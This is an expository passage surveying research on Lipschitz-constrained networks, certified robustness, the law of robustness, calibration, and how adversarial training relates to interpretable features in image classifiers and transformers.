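The product of the layers' Lipschitz constants can be far higher than the network's true constant, because the change that one layer magnifies most may not be the one that the next layer magnifies most. Suppose a layer doubles the first of two positive numbers and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse. Each layer can magnify a change by up to 2, so the product is 4, but together they leave the numbers unchanged, so the true constant is 1. With ten such pairs of layers, the product is about a million and the true constant is still 1.

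*Parseval Networks* (2017) notes that the Lipschitz constant can grow exponentially with depth, and the experiments in *Lipschitz Bound Analysis of Neural Networks* (2022) put the product of the layers' constants well above the network's actual constant. Calculating the exact constant is NP-hard even for shallow ReLU networks, as Abdeen, Kekatos and Jin (2025) explain in *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks*, so nobody knows an efficient general method. Semidefinite programming, a form of optimization over matrices, gives tighter bounds than the product, but the computation grows with the cube of the number of activations, so doubling the activations takes about eight times as much computation.

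### From a bound to a guarantee

A bound on the Lipschitz constant becomes useful when it is compared with how far the network scores its answer above the alternatives. *Lipschitz-Margin Training* (Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama, 2018) measures this with the *margin* $M$, which is the correct answer's *logit* (its score in the last layer) minus the highest other logit.

Let $\delta$ be a change to the input that moves the top logit by $a$ and a rival's logit by $b$. The lead shrinks by at most $|a| + |b|$. Both movements are part of the total change in the logits, so $a^2 + b^2 \le L^2 \lVert\delta\rVert^2$. Under that limit $|a| + |b|$ is largest when the two are equal, and it then comes to $\sqrt{2}\,L\,\lVert\delta\rVert$. The answer therefore can't change as long as

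$$\lVert \delta \rVert < \frac{M}{\sqrt{2}\,L}.$$

The right-hand side is the *certified radius*. With a margin of 1, it is 0.71 when $L = 1$ and 0.007 when $L = 100$. If pixel brightness runs from 0 to 1 in 255 steps, the larger radius covers any change to a single pixel of up to 180 steps, while the smaller covers a change of only one step.

An upper bound can replace the true $L$, but a loose bound shrinks the certified radius. Tsuzuku and colleagues measured this effect in a small image classifier. After ordinary training, the product bound was about 40 times their estimate of the true constant. The median certified radius was 0.012, while the median attack they found had length 0.97, about 80 times as large.

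They then trained the network to have a larger certified radius. During training, they raised every wrong logit by $\sqrt{2}\,c\,L$, where $c$ is the radius they wanted, so the loss was low only when the correct logit exceeded the others by at least that much. The Lipschitz bound fell to 1.4 times the estimated constant, and the median certified radius rose to 1.02, larger than the perturbation in a typical successful attack on the original network.

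Training for the certificate worked better than shrinking the weights alone. Tsuzuku and colleagues attacked a 16-layer network with changes of length 0.5 to photographs of house numbers. Two earlier methods that limit the layers' spectral norms left accuracy at 18% and 20%, no better than the 21% of a network with an ordinary penalty on large weights. Training for the certificate gave 55%, but reduced accuracy on unaltered pictures from 98.3% to 96.4%. The earlier methods had ignored batch normalization, whose rescaling can undo the penalty's effect on the weights. They thus failed to lower the network's Lipschitz constant, so their poor results are weak evidence against the value of a low constant.

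### Can a smooth network be accurate?

In the same year, Huster, Chiang and Chadha (2018), in *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples*, asked why certificates remained so weak, and first ruled out the data as the cause. In MNIST, 95% of the handwritten digits lie at least 4.06 from the nearest digit of another class. A function can therefore classify all of these digits correctly with a certified radius of about 2 by measuring the distance to the nearest labelled example. Such a function would probably do badly on new digits, but it shows that a small constant doesn't prevent a classifier from fitting the training set.

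Huster and colleagues identified the product bound, which multiplies the Lipschitz constants of a network's layers, as the obstacle. The function $|x|$ never has a slope steeper than 1. A ReLU network can compute it as $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$, with one layer that produces $x$ and $-x$ and another that adds the two ReLU outputs. If a change is measured by the largest movement of any single number, these layers have constants of 1 and 2, so the product is 2. Huster and colleagues proved that no ReLU network that computes $|x|$ can have a smaller product.

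The proof tracks the function's slope along a line. In a network with a product bound of $k$, the sizes of all the changes in slope, plus the size of the slope at each end, can't add up to more than $2k$. For $|x|$, the slope changes by 2 and has size 1 at each end, so the total is 4 and $k$ must be at least 2. A wave such as $\sin x$ adds another 4 with every cycle, so ten cycles require a bound of at least 20, although the slope never exceeds 1. Training with a penalty on the product therefore penalizes bends as well as steep slopes, and a complicated boundary needs many bends.

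Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2021), in *Pay attention to your loss*, quoted the paper by Huster and colleagues as an example of a common misconception, that Lipschitz-bounded networks can't express enough. They replied that dividing all the logits of any classifier with Lipschitz constant $L$ by $L$ gives a classifier with a constant of 1 that makes the same decisions, because the highest logit is still the highest. To show that such networks can fit anything, they trained one on CIFAR-100 images with random labels until it matched 99.96% of the labels.

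The two papers conflict less than the quotation suggests. Huster and colleagues had shown a limit of ReLU networks with a product bound, and had called for networks that could represent any smooth function with a tight bound. Béthune and colleagues used networks designed to do this. Their weight matrices are *orthogonal*, so they rotate or reflect a vector without changing its length, and the networks sort activations in pairs instead of applying the ReLU rule. Sorting $x$ and $-x$ and keeping the larger gives $|x|$ without loosening the bound. Each step, including producing $x$ and $-x$, has a Lipschitz constant of 1 by the measure Huster and colleagues used.

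The one-line argument also undermines the broad claim. Dividing the logits by $L$ divides the margin by $L$ too. A network with a margin of 1 and a constant of 100 ends up with a margin of 0.01 and a constant of 1, so its certified radius stays at 0.007. Béthune and colleagues note that the new network is as vulnerable to attack as the old one. A small Lipschitz constant alone therefore gives no robustness, which depends on the margin relative to the constant. A network gets a large relative margin only if training rewards it.

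Béthune and colleagues blamed the poor accuracy of earlier bounded networks on the loss function. Suppose two pictures from different classes lie 0.5 apart, and a network with a Lipschitz constant of 1 gives each picture a single score, positive for one class and negative for the other. The scores can differ by at most 0.5, so the best balanced choice is +0.25 and −0.25. The usual formula turns these into only 56% confidence, so the loss stays high even though both answers are right. Training tends to improve the scores of easy pictures at the expense of hard ones. If the formula first multiplies each score by 20, the same network is 99% confident and the problem disappears. With a well-chosen multiplier, a small network of this kind reached 88.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

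The multiplier also sets a trade-off between accuracy and wide margins, with higher values favouring accuracy. Béthune and colleagues proved that, at the robust extreme, the classifier with the greatest average certified radius can be barely more accurate than guessing, even when the classes don't overlap.

### The law of robustness

Large networks may have an advantage here. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved that fitting noisy data smoothly takes many more parameters (adjustable numbers) than fitting it at all. For $n$ training examples with $d$ numbers each, and a model with $p$ parameters, any function that fits the data more closely than the noise warrants has a Lipschitz constant of at least about

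$$\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}} .$$

The central assumption, *isoperimetry*, is that a smooth function of a random input nearly always stays close to its average. This holds for bell curves and spheres in many dimensions. If each label is randomly 1 or −1, a function with Lipschitz constant $L$ that is nearly flat almost everywhere fits all $n$ examples with probability at most about $e^{-nd/L^2}$. A model with $p$ parameters can represent roughly $e^{p}$ distinct functions, up to logarithmic factors in the exponent. For one of them to have a fair chance of fitting, $p$ must be at least about $nd/L^2$, which rearranges to the formula above.

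MNIST has 60,000 training images of 784 pixels. Ignoring constant factors, a model with 60,000 parameters needs a Lipschitz constant of at least 28 to fit noisy labels on a dataset of that size, and a model needs at least about 47 million parameters to do so with a Lipschitz constant of 1. Bubeck and Sellke thought the relevant dimension of real digits was much lower, perhaps 15 to 150, which lowers the requirement to between 1 and 10 million parameters. In earlier experiments on adversarially trained networks, accuracy under attack jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at 3 million. Bubeck and Sellke called this comparison "highly speculative", and their estimate is up to 50 times the number of parameters at which accuracy jumped. By the same reasoning, robust ImageNet models would need 10 to 100 billion parameters, while the largest robustly trained ones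 at the time had at most about a billion.

The theorem gives a necessary condition. A network with enough parameters can be smooth, but the theorem does not guarantee that ordinary training will find a smooth one. It also concerns fitting the training data, and Bubeck and Sellke described the link to robust accuracy on new data as an open problem.

*A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) shows that for data without the isoperimetry property, a number of parameters proportional to $n$ may be enough, which would remove the factor $d$. According to *Does Order Matter* (2026), Das and colleagues have extended laws of this type from squared error to the losses that classifiers commonly use.

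### Certified vision models with billions of parameters

For years, certified networks stayed small. Most had 32 million parameters or fewer, and gains levelled off quickly as they grew, according to *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026). One reason they stayed small was the computation needed to keep large matrices orthogonal during training. LipNeXt updates each matrix by a small rotation, using a short approximation that is accurate enough at that size, and corrects the accumulated error once per pass through the data. It combines information from neighbouring parts of an image by shifting some activations sideways by one position, which preserves distances exactly.

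*Certified accuracy* is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and whose classification is guaranteed not to change under any alteration up to a stated radius. The table gives accuracy on unaltered ImageNet images, then certified accuracy. Hu and colleagues trained a separate model for each radius. LiResNet and BRONet are earlier certified networks.

| Model (Hu and colleagues) | Parameters | Radius 36/255: accuracy / certified | Radius 1: accuracy / certified |
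|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | 45.6% / 35.0% | 18.8% / 14.2% |
| BRONet, with extra generated pictures | 86 million | 52.3% / 40.7% | not reported |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | 55.9% / 40.3% | 40.2% / 21.1% |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | 57.0% / 41.2% | 41.0% / 22.4% |

At radius 1, this is a large improvement. At radius 36/255, or 0.14, the 2-billion-parameter model beats a network less than a twentieth of its size by half a percentage point, although the smaller network was trained on extra images. On a subset of 400 ImageNet classes, making the network four times as wide raised certified accuracy at radius 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%. Increasing the depth from 64 layers to 128 gave no improvement.

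These radii are also smaller than they sound. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels contains about 150,000 numbers. Changing every one of them by a single brightness step out of 255, which nobody would notice, is a change of length 1.5, and neither guarantee covers a change that large. The models still misclassify more than 40% of ordinary pictures, while the best unconstrained classifiers misclassify around 10%. Scale has improved the guarantee but has not yet made it practical for ImageNet. The largest model is also below the range that Bubeck and Sellke estimated, but their estimate is too rough to use for predicting what a tenfold increase would bring.

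### Transformers

A *transformer* is the type of network behind current language models. Its *attention* layers let each position in a text draw on the others, with weights that depend on products of the activations. Furuya, Murari and Schönlieb (2026) note in *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers* that ordinary attention has no finite Lipschitz constant over all possible inputs, for the same reason that $x^2$ has none. A bound that holds for all inputs therefore requires a change to the design.

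To bound a transformer's Lipschitz constant, Newhouse and colleagues rescaled attention, replaced the usual sum of each layer's input and output with a weighted average, and capped the spectral norm of every weight matrix throughout training. At small scale, a transformer with a bound under 2, trained on Shakespeare, reached a lower loss than a standard baseline, though they caution that the baseline may have been poorly tuned.

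A 145-million-parameter model trained on internet text with a Lipschitz bound of 10 predicted the next token correctly 21.2% of the time, compared with 39.4% for the unconstrained baseline. To match the baseline, Newhouse and colleagues had to loosen the constraints until the bound reached $10^{264}$ and train on four times as much text. A certificate at that bound covers only changes far too small for the model's number format to represent.

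The upper bound of $10^{264}$ is probably very loose. The largest activation observed in that model, over a batch of 393,000 tokens, was 160, compared with 148,480 in the baseline. The constrained model may well be more stable in practice, but the bound can't establish this.

These experiments support the claim about stable training. The constrained transformers trained normally after the researchers removed layer normalization and other standard safeguards, while the same design without caps on the weights broke down. The researchers tested the effect of the caps directly, though only at one modest model size. The transformer with the extremely large bound also trained stably, so the benefit evidently came from limiting each layer's weights and didn't require a small Lipschitz constant for the whole network.

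Furuya and colleagues proved that a suitably designed transformer with a Lipschitz constant of 1 with respect to the token being processed can approximate any function with the same property. This purely theoretical result rules out one possible explanation for the poor accuracy at small bounds, but it doesn't show that training can find such networks or that a function of this kind can predict text well.

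### Generalization, gradients and distance

*MaxGain* (2018) cites experiments by Gouk and colleagues in which constraining the Lipschitz constant made image classifiers generalize better. Béthune and colleagues added a theoretical reason, which is that for functions with a fixed bound on the constant, the training loss approaches the loss on new data as the training set grows. This isn't true of unconstrained networks in general.

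In their own experiment, they trained networks on between 2% and 100% of the CIFAR-10 training set. With a low multiplier in the loss, accuracy was nearly the same on training and test pictures, but it levelled off at a low value on both. A small generalization gap doesn't by itself make a network useful, since a network that ignores its input has no gap either. They also proved a bound on how many examples a smooth classifier needs, whatever the network's size, provided the classifier may abstain when its margin is small. But the bound grows exponentially with the number of inputs. For ten inputs within a ball of radius 1 and a margin of 0.1, the measure of complexity it relies on can be as high as $6 \times 10^{14}$. For a photograph, the bound is vacuous in Jiang and colleagues' sense.

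The claim about gradients rests on an ideal case in which a classifier's score is exactly the distance from the input to the decision boundary, positive on one side and negative on the other. The gradient then points along the shortest route across the boundary, so its direction shows the smallest change that would alter the answer. Béthune and colleagues proved that this classifier has the largest certificates possible at the highest possible accuracy. But building it requires already knowing the best boundary. A trained network only approximates it, and the proof doesn't establish that people will find these directions in pixel space meaningful.

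A bound on the constant has also served as part of a method for uncertainty. In 2020, Jeremiah Liu and colleagues at Google introduced SNGP, short for spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process, as a cheaper alternative to the Bayesian averages and ensembles described earlier. A network can map a strange input to nearly the same activations as a familiar one, and then no later layer can tell them apart. SNGP tries to prevent this in networks whose blocks add a correction $g(x)$ to their input $x$. If $g$ has a Lipschitz constant $\alpha$ below 1, then

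$$(1-\alpha)\,\lVert x - x' \rVert \;\le\; \lVert (x + g(x)) - (x' + g(x')) \rVert \;\le\; (1+\alpha)\,\lVert x - x' \rVert ,$$

so inputs that start far apart can't end up together. A *Gaussian process* in the last layer, a method whose uncertainty grows with distance from the training examples, then turns distance into doubt.

In the original tests on images and text, SNGP was competitive with deep ensembles in accuracy, calibration and the detection of unfamiliar inputs, though it needs only one network. It depends on the lower bound, which an ordinary Lipschitz constraint doesn't provide. A function that gives every input the same output has a Lipschitz constant of zero, yet it preserves no information about distance. The guarantee also weakens with depth, since with $\alpha$ at 0.5, ten blocks may shrink a distance to about a thousandth of its size. Preserving distance between inputs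 also helps only to the extent that the distance reflects differences in meaning, and two photographs of the same dog can be further apart in pixels than a photograph of a dog and one of a wolf.

### The constant as a temperature

Rescaling a network's logits changes its confidence but not its decisions. Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues (2026) used this in *LiST* to connect the Lipschitz constant with temperature scaling. Dividing the logits by a temperature $T$ changes the network's Lipschitz constant from $L$ to $L/T$. With two possible answers, a logit lead of 2 gives 88% confidence. Dividing the logits by 4 reduces the lead to 0.5 and the confidence to 62%.

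The certified radius doesn't move, because the margin and the constant both shrink by the same factor:

$$\frac{M/T}{\sqrt{2}\,(L/T)} = \frac{M}{\sqrt{2}\,L}.$$

Temperature scaling after training can therefore repair calibration but can't add robustness. The value of $L$ fixed before training, however, affects what the network learns. Chiron and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 with a range of values of $L$. The table uses attacks of length 0.5 and certificates of radius 36/255, and gives calibration error in percentage points.

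| Network (Chiron and colleagues) | Accuracy | Calibration error | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $L = 1$ | 63.1% | 23.0, underconfident | 47.5% | 55.9% |
| $L = 4$ | 78.2% | 13.5, underconfident | 51.8% | 62.1% |
| $L = 16$ | 85.5% | 3.2, underconfident | 46.1% | 47.2% |
| $L = 32$ | 86.7% | 1.6, overconfident | 41.9% | 30.8% |
| $L = 128$ | 88.6% | 5.5, overconfident | 32.8% | 0.8% |
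| LiST | 86.6% | 0.8 | 43.3% | 34.5% |
| LiST, wider margins | 76.9% | 1.2 | 53.0% | 63.1% |

LiST (Lipschitz Scaling Training) searches for the Lipschitz constant $L$ at which the network needs no temperature correction. After each pass through the data, it finds the best temperature on held-out images and divides $L$ by it, which tightens the constraint if the network is overconfident and loosens it if the network is underconfident. Starting from values between 0.01 and 10, the search always ended near 35. At that value calibration is excellent, but certified accuracy is little more than half of what $L = 4$ gives. Another run in the paper that ended at the same constant had a certified accuracy of only 25.8%.

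A user can have both good calibration and a strong certificate. The two appear to conflict in Chiron and colleagues' comparison because it applied no correction after training to any of the networks. By their equation, temperature scaling would leave the $L = 4$ network's accuracy and certificates unchanged, and it should remove most of the network's underconfidence. Their version of LiST with wider margins, which trains the network to score the right answer above the others by a set amount, gives nearly the same result, with slightly lower accuracy and slightly higher certified accuracy. Accuracy is still about ten points lower than with plain LiST, so the conflict is between accuracy and robustness.

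An adversarially trained network in the same study kept 61.9% accuracy under attack, more than any of the bounded networks, but it had no certificate and was overconfident by 7.6 points. All these calibration figures come from ordinary test pictures. Ovadia and colleagues found that temperature scaling became much less effective on distorted pictures, and a Lipschitz constant chosen by the same criterion may have the same weakness.

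### Small changes to text

A language model represents each token by a list of numbers called an *embedding*. A Lipschitz certificate covers only small changes to embeddings, but replacing one word with another makes a large change. Newhouse and colleagues kept the root-mean-square size of embeddings at 1 or below, and two unrelated embeddings of size 1 are about 1.4 apart. They also measured changes in the output as a root-mean-square average. With some 50,000 possible tokens, that average can be small even when one logit changes a lot. Even if the top token's logit leads by 10, a Lipschitz bound of 10 guarantees the prediction only for embedding changes of up to about 0.003, which is smaller than the change any actual edit to the text makes.

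A larger radius wouldn't solve the problem, because distance between embeddings is a poor guide to whether the answer should change. Inserting "not" into an instruction is a small edit, but it should reverse the response. Translating a dangerous request into another language, or presenting it as a scene in a novel, changes nearly every token, but the model should still refuse. A mathematically smooth model could fail in both cases.

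Other failures involve no perturbation. A model may invent a citation or help with a fraud in response to an ordinary prompt. A Lipschitz bound would make it do the same for all similar prompts, so stability is valuable only when the original answer is right.

The guarantee is better suited to models that take in continuous signals. An attacker can adjust the pixels of an image given to a vision-language model as finely as the file format allows. A certified image encoder would limit how far such changes could move the activations that reach the language model. The ImageNet results suggest that such an encoder would currently also be much worse at recognizing what is in the image.

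## Adversarial training as a route to interpretable features, 2018 to 2026

A Lipschitz bound keeps a network stable by constraining its weights. *Adversarial training* aims for the same stability by training the network on the worst small perturbation of each example. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) reported an unexpected side effect of training image classifiers this way. People could make more sense of what the networks responded to, so a defence against attackers seemed to reduce opacity as well.

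The narrow claim is that adversarially trained image classifiers have gradients that people can recognize, and can be used to generate images that people can recognize. The broad claim is that robust networks are easier to understand, which can mean several things. A network has *readable gradients* if the pixels that most affect its answer form a pattern that makes sense to a person. It has *nameable units* if a person can tell what makes a single unit active. It has *recoverable circuits* if researchers can isolate a small part of it that does a particular job. Success on one of these measures is weak evidence about the other two. For example, a gradient may show that a dog's ears mattered to the answer "dog" without showing how the network computed that answer from the pixels.

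### The inner and outer loops

Ordinary training looks for weights $w$ that make the average loss $L$ low. Adversarial training looks for weights that make the loss low even after an attacker has changed each input:

$$\min_{w}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Bigl[\,\max_{\delta\in\Delta} L(x+\delta,\,y;\,w)\Bigr].$$

Here $x$ is an input, $y$ its correct answer and $\Delta$ the set of changes the attacker may make. For photographs, $\Delta$ commonly allows each pixel value to change by up to four brightness steps out of 255.

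The inner loop searches for the maximum by computing the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, moving the picture a small step in the direction that raises the loss, pulling back any pixel that has gone past the limit, and repeating this a few times. The outer loop then computes the gradient with respect to the weights at the altered picture and updates the weights to lower the loss. The worst perturbation depends on the current weights, so the inner loop has to start again at every update. With three inner steps, each update needs four gradients instead of one, so training takes roughly four times the computation. Sharpness-aware minimization has the same structure, except that its inner step perturbs the weights instead of the pixels.

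A weak inner loop can make adversarial training look more successful than it is. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (Elimadi, 2026) describes a small language model trained against a one-step attack. Its loss was 1.20 under that attack and 24.70 under a ten-step one. The model had learned to withstand only the procedure used in training, and almost any better search could defeat it.

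### Why robustness can cost accuracy

Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training on the full datasets lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures. It raised that accuracy when training examples were scarce, especially on MNIST.

They explained this with a problem simple enough for a proof. Each input belongs to class +1 or class −1 and consists of one informative number and many nearly useless ones. The informative number equals the class 95% of the time. Each of the others follows a bell curve with spread 1, centred slightly above zero for class +1 and slightly below for class −1. Suppose there are 10,000 weak numbers, centred at 0.03 and −0.03. Each one indicates the right class only 51% of the time, but their average has a spread of 0.01, so it falls on the right side of zero 99.9% of the time. A classifier designed for accuracy should therefore use the average.

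An attacker who can change every number by 0.06 can move that average from 0.03 to −0.03, which makes the 99.9% classifier wrong 99.9% of the time. The same attacker can't turn a 1 into a −1, so a classifier that relies only on the informative number is still right 95% of the time. Tsipras and colleagues call the informative number a *robust feature* and the weak ones *non-robust features*. Non-robust features help to predict the answer, but a small change can reverse which answer they indicate.

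No cleverer classifier avoids the trade-off. Take an attacked input whose informative number is correct. That number points to the true class and all the weak ones point to the other class. An untouched input from the other class looks exactly the same if its informative number happens to be wrong, which occurs 5% of the time. A classifier with 99% accuracy can afford to misclassify at most a fifth of those untouched inputs, so it can give the true class for at most a fifth of the attacked ones. Its accuracy under attack is therefore at most 19%. For a classifier with 96% accuracy the limit is 76%. In general, if the informative number is right with probability $p$ and the classifier's ordinary error rate is $\epsilon$, accuracy under attack can't exceed

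$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\epsilon .$$

The theorem applies to a problem built so that no classifier can be both robust and very accurate. Photographs may be different, since people recognize them well and aren't fooled by small changes to the pixels. But a network can still rely on non-robust features when better ones exist. In a test of linear classifiers on MNIST, the ordinary classifier gave weight even to weakly informative pixels, while the adversarially trained one ignored every pixel less informative than a certain threshold. Tsipras and colleagues then used ordinary training on only the more informative pixels, and the resulting classifier was robust. This is better evidence for the mechanism than comparing the first two classifiers alone, because it changes the features directly.

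### A training set with the wrong labels

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues tested whether photographs contain non-robust features in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019). Their best-known experiment has four steps:

1. Take a training picture, say of a dog, and choose another class, say "frog".
2. Change the picture slightly until an ordinary network classifies it as a frog.
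3. Label the altered picture "frog". To a person it still shows a dog, so the whole training set now looks mislabelled.
4. Train a new network from scratch on these pictures and test it on untouched pictures with correct labels.

The second network reached about 63% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when the researchers chose the false labels at random, compared with 10% for guessing and about 95% for ordinary training. It should have learned nothing useful from the small changes if they were meaningless quirks of the first network.

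A stricter version shifted every label by one class, so that all dogs were labelled "frog" and all frogs "horse". A network that learned only from the visible content would learn the wrong label for every class and get nearly every test picture wrong, but the new network got about 44% right. It must have learned from patterns that people can't see and that also occur in untouched pictures.

Some of the objections appeared in the journal *Distill* later that year. Gabriel Goh pointed out that the small changes may also contain faint traces of robust features. With random labels, a network could learn from these traces, which would account for part of the 63%. This explanation applies much less to the shifted version. Preetum Nakkiran made adversarial examples that fooled one network but did not transfer to others. A new network trained on them learned almost nothing about ordinary pictures,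 so some adversarial examples are bugs. The original experiment shows that useful non-robust features exist, which refutes the view that adversarial examples are always accidents of one network. It doesn't show that these features account for all adversarial examples, or what the features are.

If part of an ordinary network's accuracy comes from patterns that people can't see, an explanation in terms of features such as ears and fur will be incomplete. Adversarial training discourages networks from using those patterns, so such explanations might fit adversarially trained networks better.

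### Pictures from inside a robust network

The first evidence that adversarial training produces interpretable features was visual. Tsipras and colleagues plotted the gradient of the loss with respect to each pixel. The plots looked mostly like noise for ordinary networks, but for robust ones they tended to follow the edges and other visible parts of the object. When the researchers used robust networks to alter a picture from one class to another, the intermediate images were also clean.

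In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) examined the activations that enter a network's last layer, which they call the network's *representation* of a picture. They found that in an ordinary network, two pictures can have nearly the same representation without looking alike, which should not happen if the representation recorded what a picture shows. They adjusted the pixels of one photograph until its representation nearly matched that of a second photograph with completely different content. The adjusted picture still looked like the first.

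In an adversarially trained network, the same procedure produced a picture that resembled the second photograph. This worked from different starting pictures, from random noise, and for targets from classes missing from the training data. With only small adjustments, Engstrom and colleagues could match the target closely in the ordinary network but not in the robust one, where a match required changes far larger than those used in training. Robustness had therefore changed how the network represents pictures well outside the neighbourhood of each training example.

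Researchers also tried *feature visualization*, which means adjusting a picture to make one chosen activation as large as possible. For ordinary networks, the result is usually meaningless unless researchers add constraints that favour natural-looking pictures. For robust networks, optimizing without those constraints gave recognizable objects and textures. A given activation produced the same concept from different starting pictures, and the concept also appeared in the test photographs where that activation was largest. This consistency is a useful check, because a visualization method can produce attractive pictures that have little to do with the network.

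### Robustness as a human prior

Engstrom and colleagues explain these results by treating robustness as a *prior*, a built-in preference for some solutions over others. The engineer chooses the set $\Delta$ of changes that the network should ignore. If people ignore all of these changes too, the network can't depend on details that people don't notice, which pushes it toward the features that people use. Older designs also encode human knowledge. For example, convolutional layers apply the same weights at every position in a picture because moving an object sideways doesn't turn it into something else.

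The argument is weaker than it may seem, because insensitivity to invisible changes rules out some features that people don't use but leaves many others. If most cows in the training set stand on grass, green in the lower half of a picture is a robust feature of cows, since a change of four brightness steps can't turn a meadow into a beach. A network may rely on that green and still be perfectly robust in the technical sense.

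Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, tested how far the features agree. They searched for pictures on which two of four strong adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers confidently disagreed, with one labeling the picture a lion, for example, and the other a race car. They ran the search inside an image generator, so people could classify most of the resulting pictures. Sixty participants then chose between the two labels for 1,008 such pictures, with ten judgments for each.

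Each of the four classifiers matched participants' choices 48.6% to 51.3% of the time on pictures made so that it and another classifier would disagree. The average across classifiers had to be about 50%, because participants had to side with one of the two each time. None of the four stood out as closer to people than the rest, although people largely agreed among themselves, with the majority choice of other participants predicting the same answers with 85.0% to 86.8% accuracy.

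Another 17 robust classifiers, which played no part in making the pictures, give a fairer test. They agreed with a participant 67.3% of the time on average, compared with 81.3% between two participants. The pictures were still chosen to confuse similar networks, and agreement on ordinary photographs would surely be higher. The results are also consistent with adversarial training bringing networks closer to people. Reznik and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Golan and colleagues in which people tended to agree with robust networks over ordinary ones when the two were compared on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The robustness prior helps, but networks trained with it can still learn many features that aren't human ones.

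### Why the gradients look meaningful

Researchers called the resemblance between the gradients of robust models and visible objects *perceptually aligned gradients* before they had an explanation for it. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju, 2023) proposed an explanation based on the geometry of natural images.

Almost every possible arrangement of pixels looks like static. Natural pictures occupy a thin, curved surface, called a *manifold*, within the space of all arrangements. Some small changes to a photograph move it along this surface to another plausible photograph, such as one where an animal has a slightly longer ear or a darker coat, but most add a little static and move it off the surface. A gradient looks like a meaningful change to the picture if it points along the surface and like noise if it points off it.

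Let $g$ be the gradient of one output with respect to the pixels, and split it into a part along the surface and a part $g_{\text{off}}$ at right angles to it. A small random change $u$ moves the output by about $g\cdot u$. If $u$ has the same variance $\sigma^2$ in every direction, the average squared movement is $\sigma^2\lVert g\rVert^2$, and the part of $u$ that leads off the surface contributes $\sigma^2\lVert g_{\text{off}}\rVert^2$. The share of the network's sensitivity that comes from off-surface changes is therefore

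$$\frac{\lVert g_{\text{off}}\rVert^2}{\lVert g\rVert^2},$$

which is also the share of the squared gradient that points off the surface. If the gradient has length 3 along the surface and 4 off it, the share is 16/25, or 64%. Training that shrinks the off-surface part to 1 and leaves the other alone reduces the share to 10%. For small changes, then, having a gradient that follows the surface and being relatively insensitive to off-surface changes are the same property.

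Adversarial training penalizes sensitivity in all directions, so it isn't obvious that it should produce this property. Srinivas and colleagues point out that the network also has to classify the training pictures, which lie on the surface. It needs some sensitivity along the surface to tell cats from dogs but none in other directions, so losing sensitivity there hurts classification least.

They also proved that if the background of a picture carries no information about the class, the best possible classifier has a gradient confined to the informative part of the picture, such as the animal. This would explain why robust gradients often highlight objects and ignore their surroundings. It fits the cow example too, because when the background predicts the class, the best classifier uses it.

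In experiments, penalizing the size of the gradient directly and training on noisy pictures both had much the same effect as adversarial training. To avoid judging readability by eye, Srinivas and colleagues compared each network's gradients with those of a generative model, which indicate how to make a picture more natural. The match was closer for networks that were relatively insensitive to changes off the surface where natural pictures lie. Adversarial training therefore isn't essential to readable gradients, and any method that removes unneeded sensitivity may produce them.

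The same reasoning explains why too much robustness makes gradients less meaningful. Srinivas and colleagues distinguish three regimes. Under weak robustness, the network keeps much of its off-surface sensitivity and its gradients look noisy. In the middle regime, it keeps roughly the sensitivity that the best classifier would have. Under excessive robustness, little off-surface sensitivity is left to remove, so the network loses sensitivity to differences that matter, such as the shape of an ear, and its accuracy falls. The best amount of robustness for interpretability depends on the data.

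Srinivas and colleagues hypothesize that a gradient looks meaningful exactly when it lies on the informative part of the surface. This still needs evidence from people, because similarity to a generative model is only a stand-in for human judgment. The researchers also mention earlier work on explanation methods that produce striking images almost regardless of what the network does, so an image can look right and still reveal little about the network's computation.

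### From interpretability back to robustness

If robustness and interpretability have a common cause, training for interpretability should also make networks more robust. Several groups have found some sign of this. According to Srinivas and colleagues, Ganz and colleagues trained networks to have perceptually aligned gradients and found that the networks became more robust. Elimadi cites a 2018 study by Ross and Doshi-Velez in which penalizing input gradients made them easier to read and improved the network's resistance to adversarial examples made for other networks.

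The second result is less surprising than it sounds, because a small input gradient means that small changes to the input have little effect on the output. The penalty therefore acts on robustness directly, and would probably do so whether or not the gradients were interpretable.

*Are Inherently Interpretable Models More Robust?* (2025) tested a different kind of interpretability by comparing an ordinary network that recognizes emotions in music with a *concept bottleneck* model, which can predict only from concepts that people understand. The concept model withstood attacks better than the ordinary network and about as well as adversarially trained networks, although it was trained without adversarial examples. A plausible reason is that a narrow set of concepts gives an attacker fewer ways to change the answer. But the study covers only one model and one task, and it can't separate the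 effect of the concepts' meaning from that of the narrow bottleneck.

### What people can tell about single units

Engstrom and colleagues judged their visualizations by eye. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) measured whether such pictures help people predict what a unit does. They tested 767 units from nine image models, including an ordinary ResNet-50 and an adversarially trained one, and recorded more than 130,000 responses, 76,000 of which passed their quality checks.

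In each trial, a participant saw nine reference images that strongly activate a unit and nine that activate it least, then chose which of two new photographs activates the unit more. For example, someone who has worked out from the references that the unit responds to feathers can pick the photograph of the bird. Guessing would be correct 50% of the time. In one condition the references were natural photographs, and in the other they were synthetic images made by feature visualization.

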